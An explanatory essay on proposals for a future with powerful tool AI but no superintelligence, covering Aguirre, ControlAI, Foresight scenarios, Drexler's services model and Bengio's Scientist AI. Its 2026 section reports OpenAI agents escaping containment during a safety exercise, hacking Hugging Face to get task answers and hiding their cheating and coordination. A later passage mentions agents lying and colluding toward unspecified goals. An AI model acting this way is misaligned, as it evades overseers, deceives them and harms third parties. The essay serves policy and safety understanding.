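# A flourishing human future with powerful narrow AI and no superintelligence

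## What would it mean to have powerful AI but no superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed people and human organisations at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several of the leading AI companies say they intend to. A loose group of researchers, campaigners and legislators wants governments to stop them. Few of these people oppose AI itself. They want it for medicine, science and ordinary prosperity, under human direction, and they think most of what people hope to get from AI does not require superintelligence. They envisage a world where people have very powerful AI but choose not to build superintelligence.

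Whether a world with powerful AI but no superintelligence is possible, or attractive, depends a good deal on where one draws the line between the two, and writers on AI use both terms loosely.

### The basic terms

Narrow AI is a system built for one domain, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures. It can be powerful within that domain. The best chess programs beat every human player, but they can't do anything else without retraining. The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) connects narrowness with predictability. We can predict that a top chess program will keep playing chess, even though nobody can predict its moves (or they could beat it).

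A general model is a single AI model that can do many kinds of intellectual work, including work it wasn't trained for. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Developers begin by training them to predict text, and doing this well takes so many different abilities that the models acquire many of them, including some their makers didn't intend or expect. Some people have called these models narrow because their training begins with that one task, but Aguirre rejects this, and it is hard to disagree with him.

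An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The same general model can be an agent or not, depending on how people set it up. It is not an agent if it only answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. It becomes one when someone gives it a web browser, a computer to run programs on and an instruction to keep going until the job is done. Many systems fall between the two.

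Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all intellectual work and can act on its own. Other definitions set the bar lower or higher. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets it at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs at or above the level of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no individual person has ever done. A company could therefore announce AGI by the DeepMind standard and still be some way short of Aguirre's.

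The term "superintelligence" has the same problem, and a court might have to interpret its definition. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology so that the experts can't win by building a superintelligence first. They exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public declaration released in October 2025, sets a lower bar. It describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

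A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar uses another definition of superintelligence. Joey Cappelletti (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second half of that definition does not mention generality. The first half, at least as summarized, leaves open which cognitive abilities count, and machines have exceeded people at some of them for decades.

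### Aguirre's three-property test

Aguirre avoids the dispute over "human level" AI by considering three properties separately: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence, which others call capability (competence at the tasks in question). He considers the danger most acute when a system is high in all three, a combination he regarded in 2025 as still unique to humans. That combination would also let machines replace people wholesale.

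A system high in autonomy, generality and capability is harder to control than one that is limited in any of the three. If a system has little autonomy, a person has to act on its output before it affects the world. If it has little generality, it may be brilliant, but people know what sort of thing it will do. And if it is no more capable than a person, people can draw on some experience of dealing with clever individuals who have their own plans and who, as Aguirre notes, are more or less manageable.

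The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give rough thresholds for when an AI system's autonomy, generality and capability count as strong. Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and has a significant ability to learn new ones. Capability is strong if the system matches human experts at whatever it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

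| System | High autonomy | High generality | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | No | No | Yes |
| A driverless car | Yes | No | Yes, if it drives as well as a skilled driver |
| A chat model that only answers questions | No, unless someone can easily turn it into an agent | Yes | Yes, for the best models |
| A team of AI agents running a research project | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the work is of expert quality |

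AlphaFold is the easy case because it far outperforms people at one task and does nothing else. Aguirre would let anyone train such a system freely, and would ask for a safety case (a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe) only where the use seems to call for one. He would regulate some systems more heavily, such as an expert virology system, even if they were narrow and never acted on their own. So the test is mainly a guide to the risk of losing control of an AI. Misuse is a separate risk, since a narrow system can still be very useful to someone who wants to kill people.

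A driverless car acts on its own among people it could kill, but it is far from the dangerous combination because it only drives. Aguirre would leave it under existing regulation. He acknowledges that the car complicates the idea of narrowness. Driving is nominally one task, and fairly small AI systems do it fairly reliably, but a system needs extensive knowledge of the world to be as reliable as road safety requires. If engineers supply that knowledge by putting a general model in the car, the "No" under generality becomes harder to defend.

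The test is harder to apply to the chat model. Aguirre accepts a general and highly capable system if it is "passive", meaning largely incapable of independent action, and he lists GPT-4 among systems without strong autonomy. But the system must stay passive even under modest modification, and he notes that a wrapper, a fairly simple program around the model, can turn a language model into an agent. A company might meet this condition if it keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers only type questions, but probably not if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

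The research team has all three, provided that its work is good enough. It is less obvious whether to test each agent or the whole team. Each agent might be fairly limited even if the team is not, and Genewein and colleagues point out that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Testing agents one at a time would miss what they can do together.

Aguirre favours composite systems, in which engineers join several limited AI components and ordinary programs so that people can inspect and direct the whole. Such a system may be highly general and highly capable if it stays under meaningful human control, which means that people understand what it is doing, make its important decisions and can override it. A laboratory where scientists choose the hypotheses and approve the experiments could be permitted even if it used much of the same software as the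 autonomous team. The difference would be who makes the decisions, which is harder for an inspector to check than the number of chips in a building.

Aguirre's scheme would allow a system with all three properties if its developer got approval in advance, provided a safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within set bounds, and included an off-switch that nobody can remove. Systems above a cap on computing power would be prohibited outright until governments agreed to lift the prohibition. But when Aguirre wrote, engineers could mathematically prove only simple safety properties of quite short programs, so requiring a safety case would probably have amounted to a ban on the most powerful agents.

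### Why "narrow" is the wrong word for what would remain

Most of the proposed alternatives to superintelligence include more than "narrow AI", though people often describe them that way. Aguirre would keep narrow systems, but also general "oracles", which only answer questions, and general systems at around human level. He is also interested in mixtures. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power might use half of it to train a general model and the other half to make that model superhuman in a few fields. The result would be outstanding only in those fields, but it would hardly be narrow, because it would know enough about everything to avoid stupid mistakes.

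Other proposals are less specific about which AI would remain, but they don't limit it to single-purpose systems either. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* welcomes "innovative AI tools" without saying how general they may be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI applications that are safe. Many current applications run on general models. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would take away the chatbots people use every day, and none of these proposals calls for that.

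"Tool AI" is a better label than "narrow AI". It means AI that people direct and can stop, and that lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability. In a tool-AI world, people choose not to build superintelligence and rely on tool AI instead. Tool AI can still be dangerous. Aguirre likens it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and people do get hurt by chainsaws.

### For how long?

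The proposals also differ over whether the restriction should ever end. Some people would wait until stated conditions are met, some would wait indefinitely, and some would never build superintelligence.

The most common position is to wait until certain conditions are met. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until development can proceed without the risks, and set no date. Aguirre, too, wants AGI and superintelligence kept out "at least for a while". He argues from option value, the benefit of waiting when a choice can be made later but cannot be undone once made. If superintelligence does hold some enormous benefit that tools cannot deliver, people can still get it later, once they know how to do so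 safely, but if they rush and lose control, they get no second attempt. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would come later, and calls this a real drawback. He writes that "almost everyone" would still reap the rewards, presumably excluding those who die in the meantime.

Those who would wait indefinitely make the same kind of argument but have little hope that the conditions will be met. An essay in Persuasion calls for an international prohibition, arguing that no technical solution is in sight for keeping people in control of far more capable machines. The British peer Lord Hunt writes of a prohibition for the foreseeable future in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

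Bernie Sanders' bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI, but only until a new federal department had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

One argument for never building superintelligence is that controlling it is impossible. Scientific American's opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued in 2022 that people cannot understand or predict even present systems well enough to control their successors. If he is right, a ban that lifts once superintelligence can be controlled would never lift either. It would differ from a permanent ban only if somebody solved the problem of control. Anyone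 who still supported a permanent ban then would have to believe that even a safe superintelligence would be bad for people, perhaps because it would leave them nothing important to decide.

Not all of the bill's supporters seem to go that far. Cappelletti quotes an OpenAI researcher who thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", and a Google DeepMind engineer who calls a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Both give reasons to wait, although the law they support would be permanent. A later Congress could still repeal it.

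The *Statement on Superintelligence* is also unclear about whether the ban it calls for is temporary. One signatory, the blogger Zvi, read it as temporary and titled his post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Another, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The text supports both readings because it sets conditions for ending the ban but no date, so how long signatories expect the ban to last depends on how soon they expect those conditions to be met.

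### Where AI stands in December 2026

When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, he could give no example of full AGI, and companies were still working towards the dangerous combination of properties. That has changed. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the autonomous discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

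Control of AI has already failed on occasion. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assigned task. The agents also tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

None of this is superintelligence by the DeepMind definition. But agents that can do these things, built on a general model, look strong in autonomy, generality and capability by Aguirre's thresholds, and people already use them. A government that wanted a tool-AI world in 2026 would have to license, limit or withdraw existing systems as well as forbid future ones. Sanders and Casar have drafted a bill that provides for this. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous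 capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, from the most advanced systems.

Aguirre's original position has become harder to defend. He judged tool AI "probably manageable" if it stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, and the best systems are now well beyond that. He also warned that rolling back a system is exceedingly difficult once it has been deployed and its level of capability has spread. Anyone who still favors the future he described has to argue either that governments can manage that rollback or that people can keep control of much more powerful tools than he had in mind.

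## Who has proposed such a future, and what would they build?

Aguirre has made the fullest case for a world of tool AI, but others have described similar futures. ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit, has a three-phase plan. The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that supports work on emerging technology, has imagined how the years up to 2035 might go. Mustafa Suleyman, of Microsoft, has described a kind of "superintelligence" that would mostly work in one domain. Two computer scientists at Princeton think AI will stay a tool without drastic measures.

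### Aguirre's tools

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says he thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" of AI's benefit if they stopped short of superintelligence, partly because they have barely begun to use the AI they already have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 would be enough to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth", even if companies built nothing larger. That is one economist's guess, but it shows how much Aguirre expects from systems that are already outdated in 2026. He also notes that AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so a cap on computing power could stop superintelligence without restricting systems like AlphaFold.

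He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, and that biologists and chemists would make enormous gains with better tools. He would rather give scientists those tools than build "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". This is a fair argument, though a million extra geniuses would presumably be useful too.

Aguirre wants the US government to run an Apollo project for trustworthy AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project would pay for security mechanisms built into AI chips, ways to prove mathematically that a system has an off-switch, and AI tools that rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure. It would also fund scientific research that uses AI. He expects the AI industry to remain enormous and to have more room for new companies, and he is baffled that venture capitalists want a superintelligence that would "eat all of the startups as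 a snack".

Aguirre's ideas for public life are more unusual. People could "talk to a city" by questioning an AI system that draws on the views and needs of millions of residents. AI mediators could help settle disputes between large groups. Everyone could have an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests ahead of its maker's. He thinks current AI could already improve public debate in these ways, but that the market won't produce the tools by itself.

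Aguirre would also strictly limit the release of powerful models that anyone can modify, because users can remove the safety measures. He would outlaw AI that impersonates people. For systems that act on their own, he wants developers to give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do in other industries where failures kill people.

By May 2026 he had widened the argument in a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. He objects to AI companies racing to capture people's attention, win their emotional attachment, automate their jobs and build superintelligence. He wants purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

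This program is broader than the 2025 one. A companion chatbot that only talks has little autonomy and would pass the three-property test, but it is a clear example of the race for attachment. Aguirre now seems to care as much about whether AI replaces people as about whether they can control it. It is harder to write a rule about replacement, because the same translation program can help one translator and put another out of work.

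### ControlAI's three phases

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. *A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and proposes a plan to solve the problem for at least 20 years. The plan has three phases, called Safety, Stability and Flourishing. In the first, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. In the second, they would set up international institutions to keep rivalry from causing those rules to collapse.

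Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the rules in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He distinguishes software that people write from what he calls "found systems", which developers grow by mathematical optimisation and don't fully understand. Under his rules, found systems must not improve other found systems. An AI company could still use AI to transcribe its meetings, and Nvidia could use it to design chips, but developers could not use GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5. Miotti admits that these uses fall on a spectrum, and would leave marginal cases to the courts.

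He would also forbid any AI that can break out of the environment its developers put it in, and any AI that is "unbounded". An AI is bounded if its developer can say before release what it will and won't be able to do. This is easy for AlphaFold, which has no way of hacking a computer. To show that a general model can't do chemistry, the developer might have to show that its training data contained no chemistry and that the model hadn't worked any out from the other data. Miotti believes people can bound general systems in principle, but says nobody has done it.

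OpenAI's early signs of self-improvement and its escaped agents suggest that AI companies have already crossed some of these lines. A government that adopted ControlAI's rules now would first have to stop work that is under way.

Miotti specifies 20 years because, he says, a number makes planners check whether their measures would hold for that long. He also thinks governments need the time, and notes that some people consider 20 years too short. He says that at current rates, even without superintelligence, people would automate the vast majority of labour, and work and education would be completely different within five to ten years.

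The Flourishing phase depends on a science of intelligence that does not yet exist. Miotti compares the present to the time before anyone could measure temperature. People can tell that a mouse is smarter than a flower, but they have no scale for comparing a mouse, a person and a language model. With such a scale and a theory behind it, engineers could estimate where superintelligence begins and stay below that point by a safety margin, just as they design bridges to bear more than the expected load. ControlAI proposes that people then develop "transformative AI", powerful enough to automate whatever work they choose, while deciding together what to leave to humans. Miotti thinks that should include political leadership.

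His interviewer, Gus Docker, doubted that the science would come first. He said inventors usually tinker, sell something somewhat unsafe and improve it, and that a grand theory comes only later, as with the steam engine. Miotti replied that people can learn from a factory explosion because it doesn't end human history, while a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. He also wants researchers to start measuring now, by giving AI systems the same tasks as remote workers and comparing the results. His reply is a good reason to want the theory first, but it doesn't show whether anyone can produce it in 20 years.

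*A Narrow Path* promises an end to disease and extreme poverty, virtually limitless energy, longer and healthier lives, and travel through the cosmos. Enthusiasts for superintelligence promise much the same benefits.

### Two pictures of 2035

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the Foresight Institute's two scenarios, published in 2025 as *AI Pathways*. They drew on interviews and comments from researchers, economists and technologists, and wanted to make two often-mentioned futures concrete enough for people to criticise. The institute's announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, describes the scenarios as "not predictions or endorsements".

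In the Tool AI scenario, AI systems are powerful but controllable and have limited agency. Its premise is that developers could get many of the benefits people expect from AGI by scaling up systems that assist people rather than act for them. The contributors included Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek, and researchers at Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, so the idea has some sympathisers inside the companies that are trying to build AGI. Erkers discussed the scenario's possible trade-offs, including one between safety and speed, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025).

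Poverty persists in the scenario. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Petrini and Erkers evidently expect tools alone to automate a great deal of work.

The companion scenario takes its name, d/acc, from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines and secure software, without handing control to a central authority. In the Foresight Institute's version, the "d" covers decentralised, democratic and defensive. Neighbourhoods earn money by supplying the grid from their own solar panels and batteries, and can disconnect from it in an emergency. Local farms in shipping containers and seed co-operatives back up large-scale agriculture. Scientists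 divide their careers among universities, open-source projects, commercial work and prediction markets, where people bet on whether results will hold up.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute announced the project, found some of this implausible. He wrote that batteries are far too expensive for several days' storage, that growing food under artificial light is inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise. In the scenario itself, only rich communities can afford days of backup power, a drawback that divides the country into the "resilient" and the "brittle".

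Erkers also discussed combining the two pathways. They are easily compatible on better vaccines and secure software, but they conflict over access to powerful AI models. A supporter of decentralisation might want everyone to have these models, while Aguirre would tightly restrict them.

### Superintelligence within a domain

Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025 as chief executive of Microsoft AI. He wants extremely advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He describes a system that is aimed at particular problems, tends to specialise in one domain, and works within limits, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous entity. His examples are expert medical diagnosis, plentiful clean energy, and an AI companion for everyone.

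In medicine, he could point to a Microsoft system that had correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Practising doctors had managed about 20%, but they had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap in an ordinary hospital would be smaller.

A system that diagnoses better than any doctor and does nothing else is narrow AI, even if Microsoft calls it superintelligence, and most people who want to ban superintelligence would welcome it. The AI companion is less clearly narrow, because it would have to be general to be of much use. Its safety would therefore depend on limiting its autonomy or capability, and the company selling it would have a reason to keep increasing both.

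In his essay, Suleyman describes what Microsoft intends to build and sets no end date for the limits. The essay doesn't bind Microsoft's competitors. Aguirre and ControlAI want governments involved because they don't believe a company that holds back can make its rivals do the same.

### The case for ordinary policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists, also want AI to remain a tool that people control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping it one requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society over decades, and that people and institutions will shape it as it does. They put electricity and the internet in the same class, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

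Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and getting people to adopt them. Each step can only happen so fast. A new model may appear in months, but a hospital has to test it, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is to blame when it makes a mistake. So a sudden gain in capability need not give AI systems sudden power over the world. They expect much of people's work to become supervising AI, and they expect companies to stay in control partly because an unreliable system makes little business sense. They would rely on familiar measures, such as monitoring, audits and restrictions on what a system can access, and would make society more resilient to failures.

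"AI as Normal Technology" argues against keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if those few make a mistake. It also argues that drastic controls would make things worse if AI is a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aguirre about whether a tool-AI world needs anyone to bring it about. Their argument about slow adoption has held up better than the rest, since slow adoption in hospitals and government offices is compatible with the rapid gains of 2026. But adoption had little to do with the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents, because the company was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI should have restricted access more carefully, an ordinary precaution of the kind they recommend. Whether such precautions are enough depends on how often they fail and how much damage a failure can do, and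 the failure rate now looks higher than it did in 2025.

### The two public statements

Many more people have signed short declarations than have written plans. The initial signatories of the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

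The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also polled 2,000 American adults. Some 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would wait and people who would never go ahead, so it is a poor measure of support for a permanent ban.

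A coalition drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the press release *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 4 March 2026). Its 33 principles range from labels on AI-generated content to criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It promises "unprecedented health and prosperity", along with stronger families and self-government.

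The signatories would lift a prohibition on superintelligence on nearly the same conditions as the October statement, broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. The October text requires a consensus that the work "will be done" safely, while the March text requires only a consensus that it "can be done" safely. The March condition is weaker, because a scientist might well believe that a careful laboratory could do the work safely but that the existing laboratories won't.

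Other principles, which have no end date, bar developers from designing AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction. They also require that people be able to understand and override AI systems. Even if the prohibition were lifted, these rules would still exclude most of what people usually imagine superintelligence to be.

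*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has signatures from 908 individuals and 313 organisations. Bengio, Bannon and Rice signed again, and so did Aguirre, Miotti, the economists Daron Acemoğlu and David Autor, and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Some organisations signed with reservations. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, supports the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement asking that workers be involved in how companies develop and use AI.

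Suleyman also signed, endorsing a ban on superintelligence while leading work on what he calls superintelligence. These positions can be consistent if he means the ban to cover general systems and not his own domain-specific ones, but a regulator would need a definition that separates the two.

The accompanying survey, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), questioned 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. It found that 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is scientific consensus and strong public support, while 9% disagreed.

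In the survey's best-known result, voters preferred human control to speed by 80% to 10%. The pollsters asked them to choose between two descriptions. In one, AI serves people without replacing them, society protects children and privacy, and companies answer for harm. In the other, AI moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, and markets decide what works. The first was the choice of 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's.

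These results are hard to interpret. Someone who wanted strict rules for children's chatbots and rapid progress in medical AI could choose only one description, and most people would probably choose the one that mentioned children. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for the principles it was testing, and was spending up to $8 million on advertising for AI regulation at about the same time. Support for a conditional ban is probably real, since so few people opposed it even when asked about it separately. But respondents were not told about the ban's possible downsides, such as a delay in finding a cure for a disease they have.

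### Does anyone mean "never"?

The proposals differ more over time than over anything else.

| Proposal | How long people go without superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Aguirre | "At least for a while", until a guarantee of safety and benefit |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years |
| Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario | To 2035, where the scenario stops |
| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | No stated end to the limits |
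| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Until scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
| The Sanders and Casar bill | Permanently, unless Congress repeals it |

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim 2025 forecast of AI's course, wants only to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough to be ready. Its members share many of ControlAI's fears but see a tool-AI world as a time to prepare.

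Most of the people Petrini and Erkers consulted seem to have had something similar in mind. According to the scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool-AI future, "at least for the near term". The same reader who had doubts about the batteries found this surprising. In his survey of Effective Altruism Forum users, only one of 39 votes went to banning AI agents, though he noted that his question implied a permanent ban. A member of the project team replied that her interviewees saw tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and might have reacted differently to a future "locked in forever". She thought they valued it for keeping the choice open. Thirteen contributors and 39 votes are small samples, and neither group represents the public, but both suggest that people are less enthusiastic about restricting AI to tools if the restriction is permanent.

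It is less clear whether ControlAI wants to avoid superintelligence permanently or only delay it. Its plan would prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years, and Miotti describes the Flourishing phase that follows as transformative AI and "not super intelligence". He speaks of finding the line and staying below it, which sounds permanent. But he also introduces the plan as a way for humanity to "survive superintelligence" and flourish afterwards. His case rests on problems that people have not yet solved, so someone could accept all of it and still want superintelligence once they are solved.

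Aguirre has a similar difficulty. He wants to wait for a guarantee, but he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that true superintelligence is not going to be controllable, in which case "at least for a while" would mean forever.

Sanders and Casar are among the few who ask outright for a permanent ban. Stop AI, a small American protest group, also campaigns for one because it fears extinction and mass unemployment. Roman Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligence can't be controlled would rule it out for good, but he signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, though he presumably doesn't expect anyone to meet them.

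The requirement of public buy-in could also make the prohibition permanent without anyone arguing for permanence. Even if scientists one day agree that superintelligence can be safe, the public might still refuse it for religious reasons or because people like having work to do, and the declaration doesn't require them to give a reason.

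## How can an AI system be powerful without being a general agent?

Advocates of a tool-AI world assume that engineers can make a system extremely capable without giving it goals and the freedom to pursue them. Researchers have worked out three ways to do this: divide the work among many limited services, build a system that predicts but never acts, or let an AI act only within proven limits.

### Comprehensive AI Services

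In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people worried about AI should picture a large collection of services instead of a single mind with a purpose. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, defines a service as an AI system that produces a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and time.

Drexler's main example is translation. To translate a chemistry textbook very well, a system might need more knowledge of chemistry than most chemists have. But its task ends when it returns the translated text, and doesn't require money, allies or long-term plans. If its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, the training penalizes any computation that doesn't help it translate.

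Drexler claims that enough services could together do nearly everything people want from AGI, because some of them would develop new services. For example, someone who needed a system for designing bridges would describe the need to the development services, which would ask questions, suggest an approach, build the system, test it and monitor it in use. The finished system would not contain the machinery for developing AI and would not change itself, so engineers could test it thoroughly before release.

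Drexler's architecture is a design for superintelligence without a superintelligent agent, and many people who want to ban superintelligence would reject it. Drexler reasons that if AI can speed up every human task, it can speed up AI research too, and he thinks AI-driven research could be fast and safe. ControlAI's rule that "found systems" must not improve other found systems would forbid this use of AI to develop AI, which is what makes the scheme comprehensive. A tool-AI world could still use the architecture if people did the development, but it would get new services more slowly.

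Drexler also considers how an AI could give advice without manipulating anyone. Training an adviser to produce good results rewards exaggeration, because a plan produces results only if the client adopts it. Drexler would instead score the adviser on how well the plan would work if the client adopted it. Suppose a plan would be worth 100 points if adopted. Under the first rule, it scores 50 on average if the client has an even chance of accepting it, and 90 if the adviser can raise that chance to 90% through persuasion. Under Drexler's rule, it scores 100 either way, so persuasion doesn't raise the score. He admits that companies competing for customers may still prefer advice that people like to hear.

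Drexler expects people to keep making the big decisions. If an AI can make an excellent decision, it can also offer excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one. He makes an exception for work such as missile defence and financial trading, where a delay of a few seconds could do serious harm.

Some of this already existed in 2019. Companies sold translation, speech recognition and image recognition as services, and researchers were using AI to find better designs for neural networks. But AI then developed somewhat differently from how many readers of the report expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written more than four years later, argues that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The post's author had come away from the report picturing companies training a separate model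 from scratch for each task in the economy.

Today a translation service and a programming service may be the same model with different instructions. Drexler always allowed a service to have broad knowledge, but this means that the limits on a service lie mostly in its instructions and permissions, which are easier to change than what a model knows.

Drexler also thought that AI systems would find it hard to collude, because collusion is fragile and people could easily disrupt it. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) discusses recent incidents in which agents coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. These incidents involved agents rather than bounded services, so they don't refute Drexler, but they are a good reason not to build every service and its inspector from copies of one model.

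### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio traces the danger to how developers train AI. A language model learns to continue text written by people, who have goals such as staying alive. Developers then reward the model for answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions to be dangerous. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to state how probable an answer is. By Aguirre's test, it would be general and capable but not autonomous.

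The system would have two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories about what causes what and gives each a weight based on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. In the standard version of this rule, each extra bit of information needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and has to fit the evidence better to make up the difference.

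The second part, an inference machine, answers questions by consulting all the theories and not just the best one:

*P*(outcome) = Σ *P*(theory) × *P*(outcome | theory)

The probability of an outcome is the sum, over all theories, of each theory's probability times the probability that theory gives the outcome. Nobody could list every theory, so developers would train a neural network to approximate the sum.

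The formula can serve as a safety check on other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's computers, and the hospital blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm. Two theories fit what is known about the computers, and under one of them the patch might disable some old infusion pumps.

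| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured theory | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rival theory | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 |
| Combined risk | | | 0.0209 |

The combined risk is about 2.1%, twice the limit, so the hospital blocks the patch. Using only the favoured theory, it would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and gone ahead. Almost all the combined risk comes from the rival theory, which is probably false. The hospital could test the patch on a spare pump and approve it if the result lowered the rival theory's weight below about 4.5%.

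The check protects only against dangers that at least one theory predicts. If no theory includes the pumps, the sum will be small and the hospital will install the patch. People also have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit. Rejecting the patch can also be dangerous, since it might have closed a security hole.

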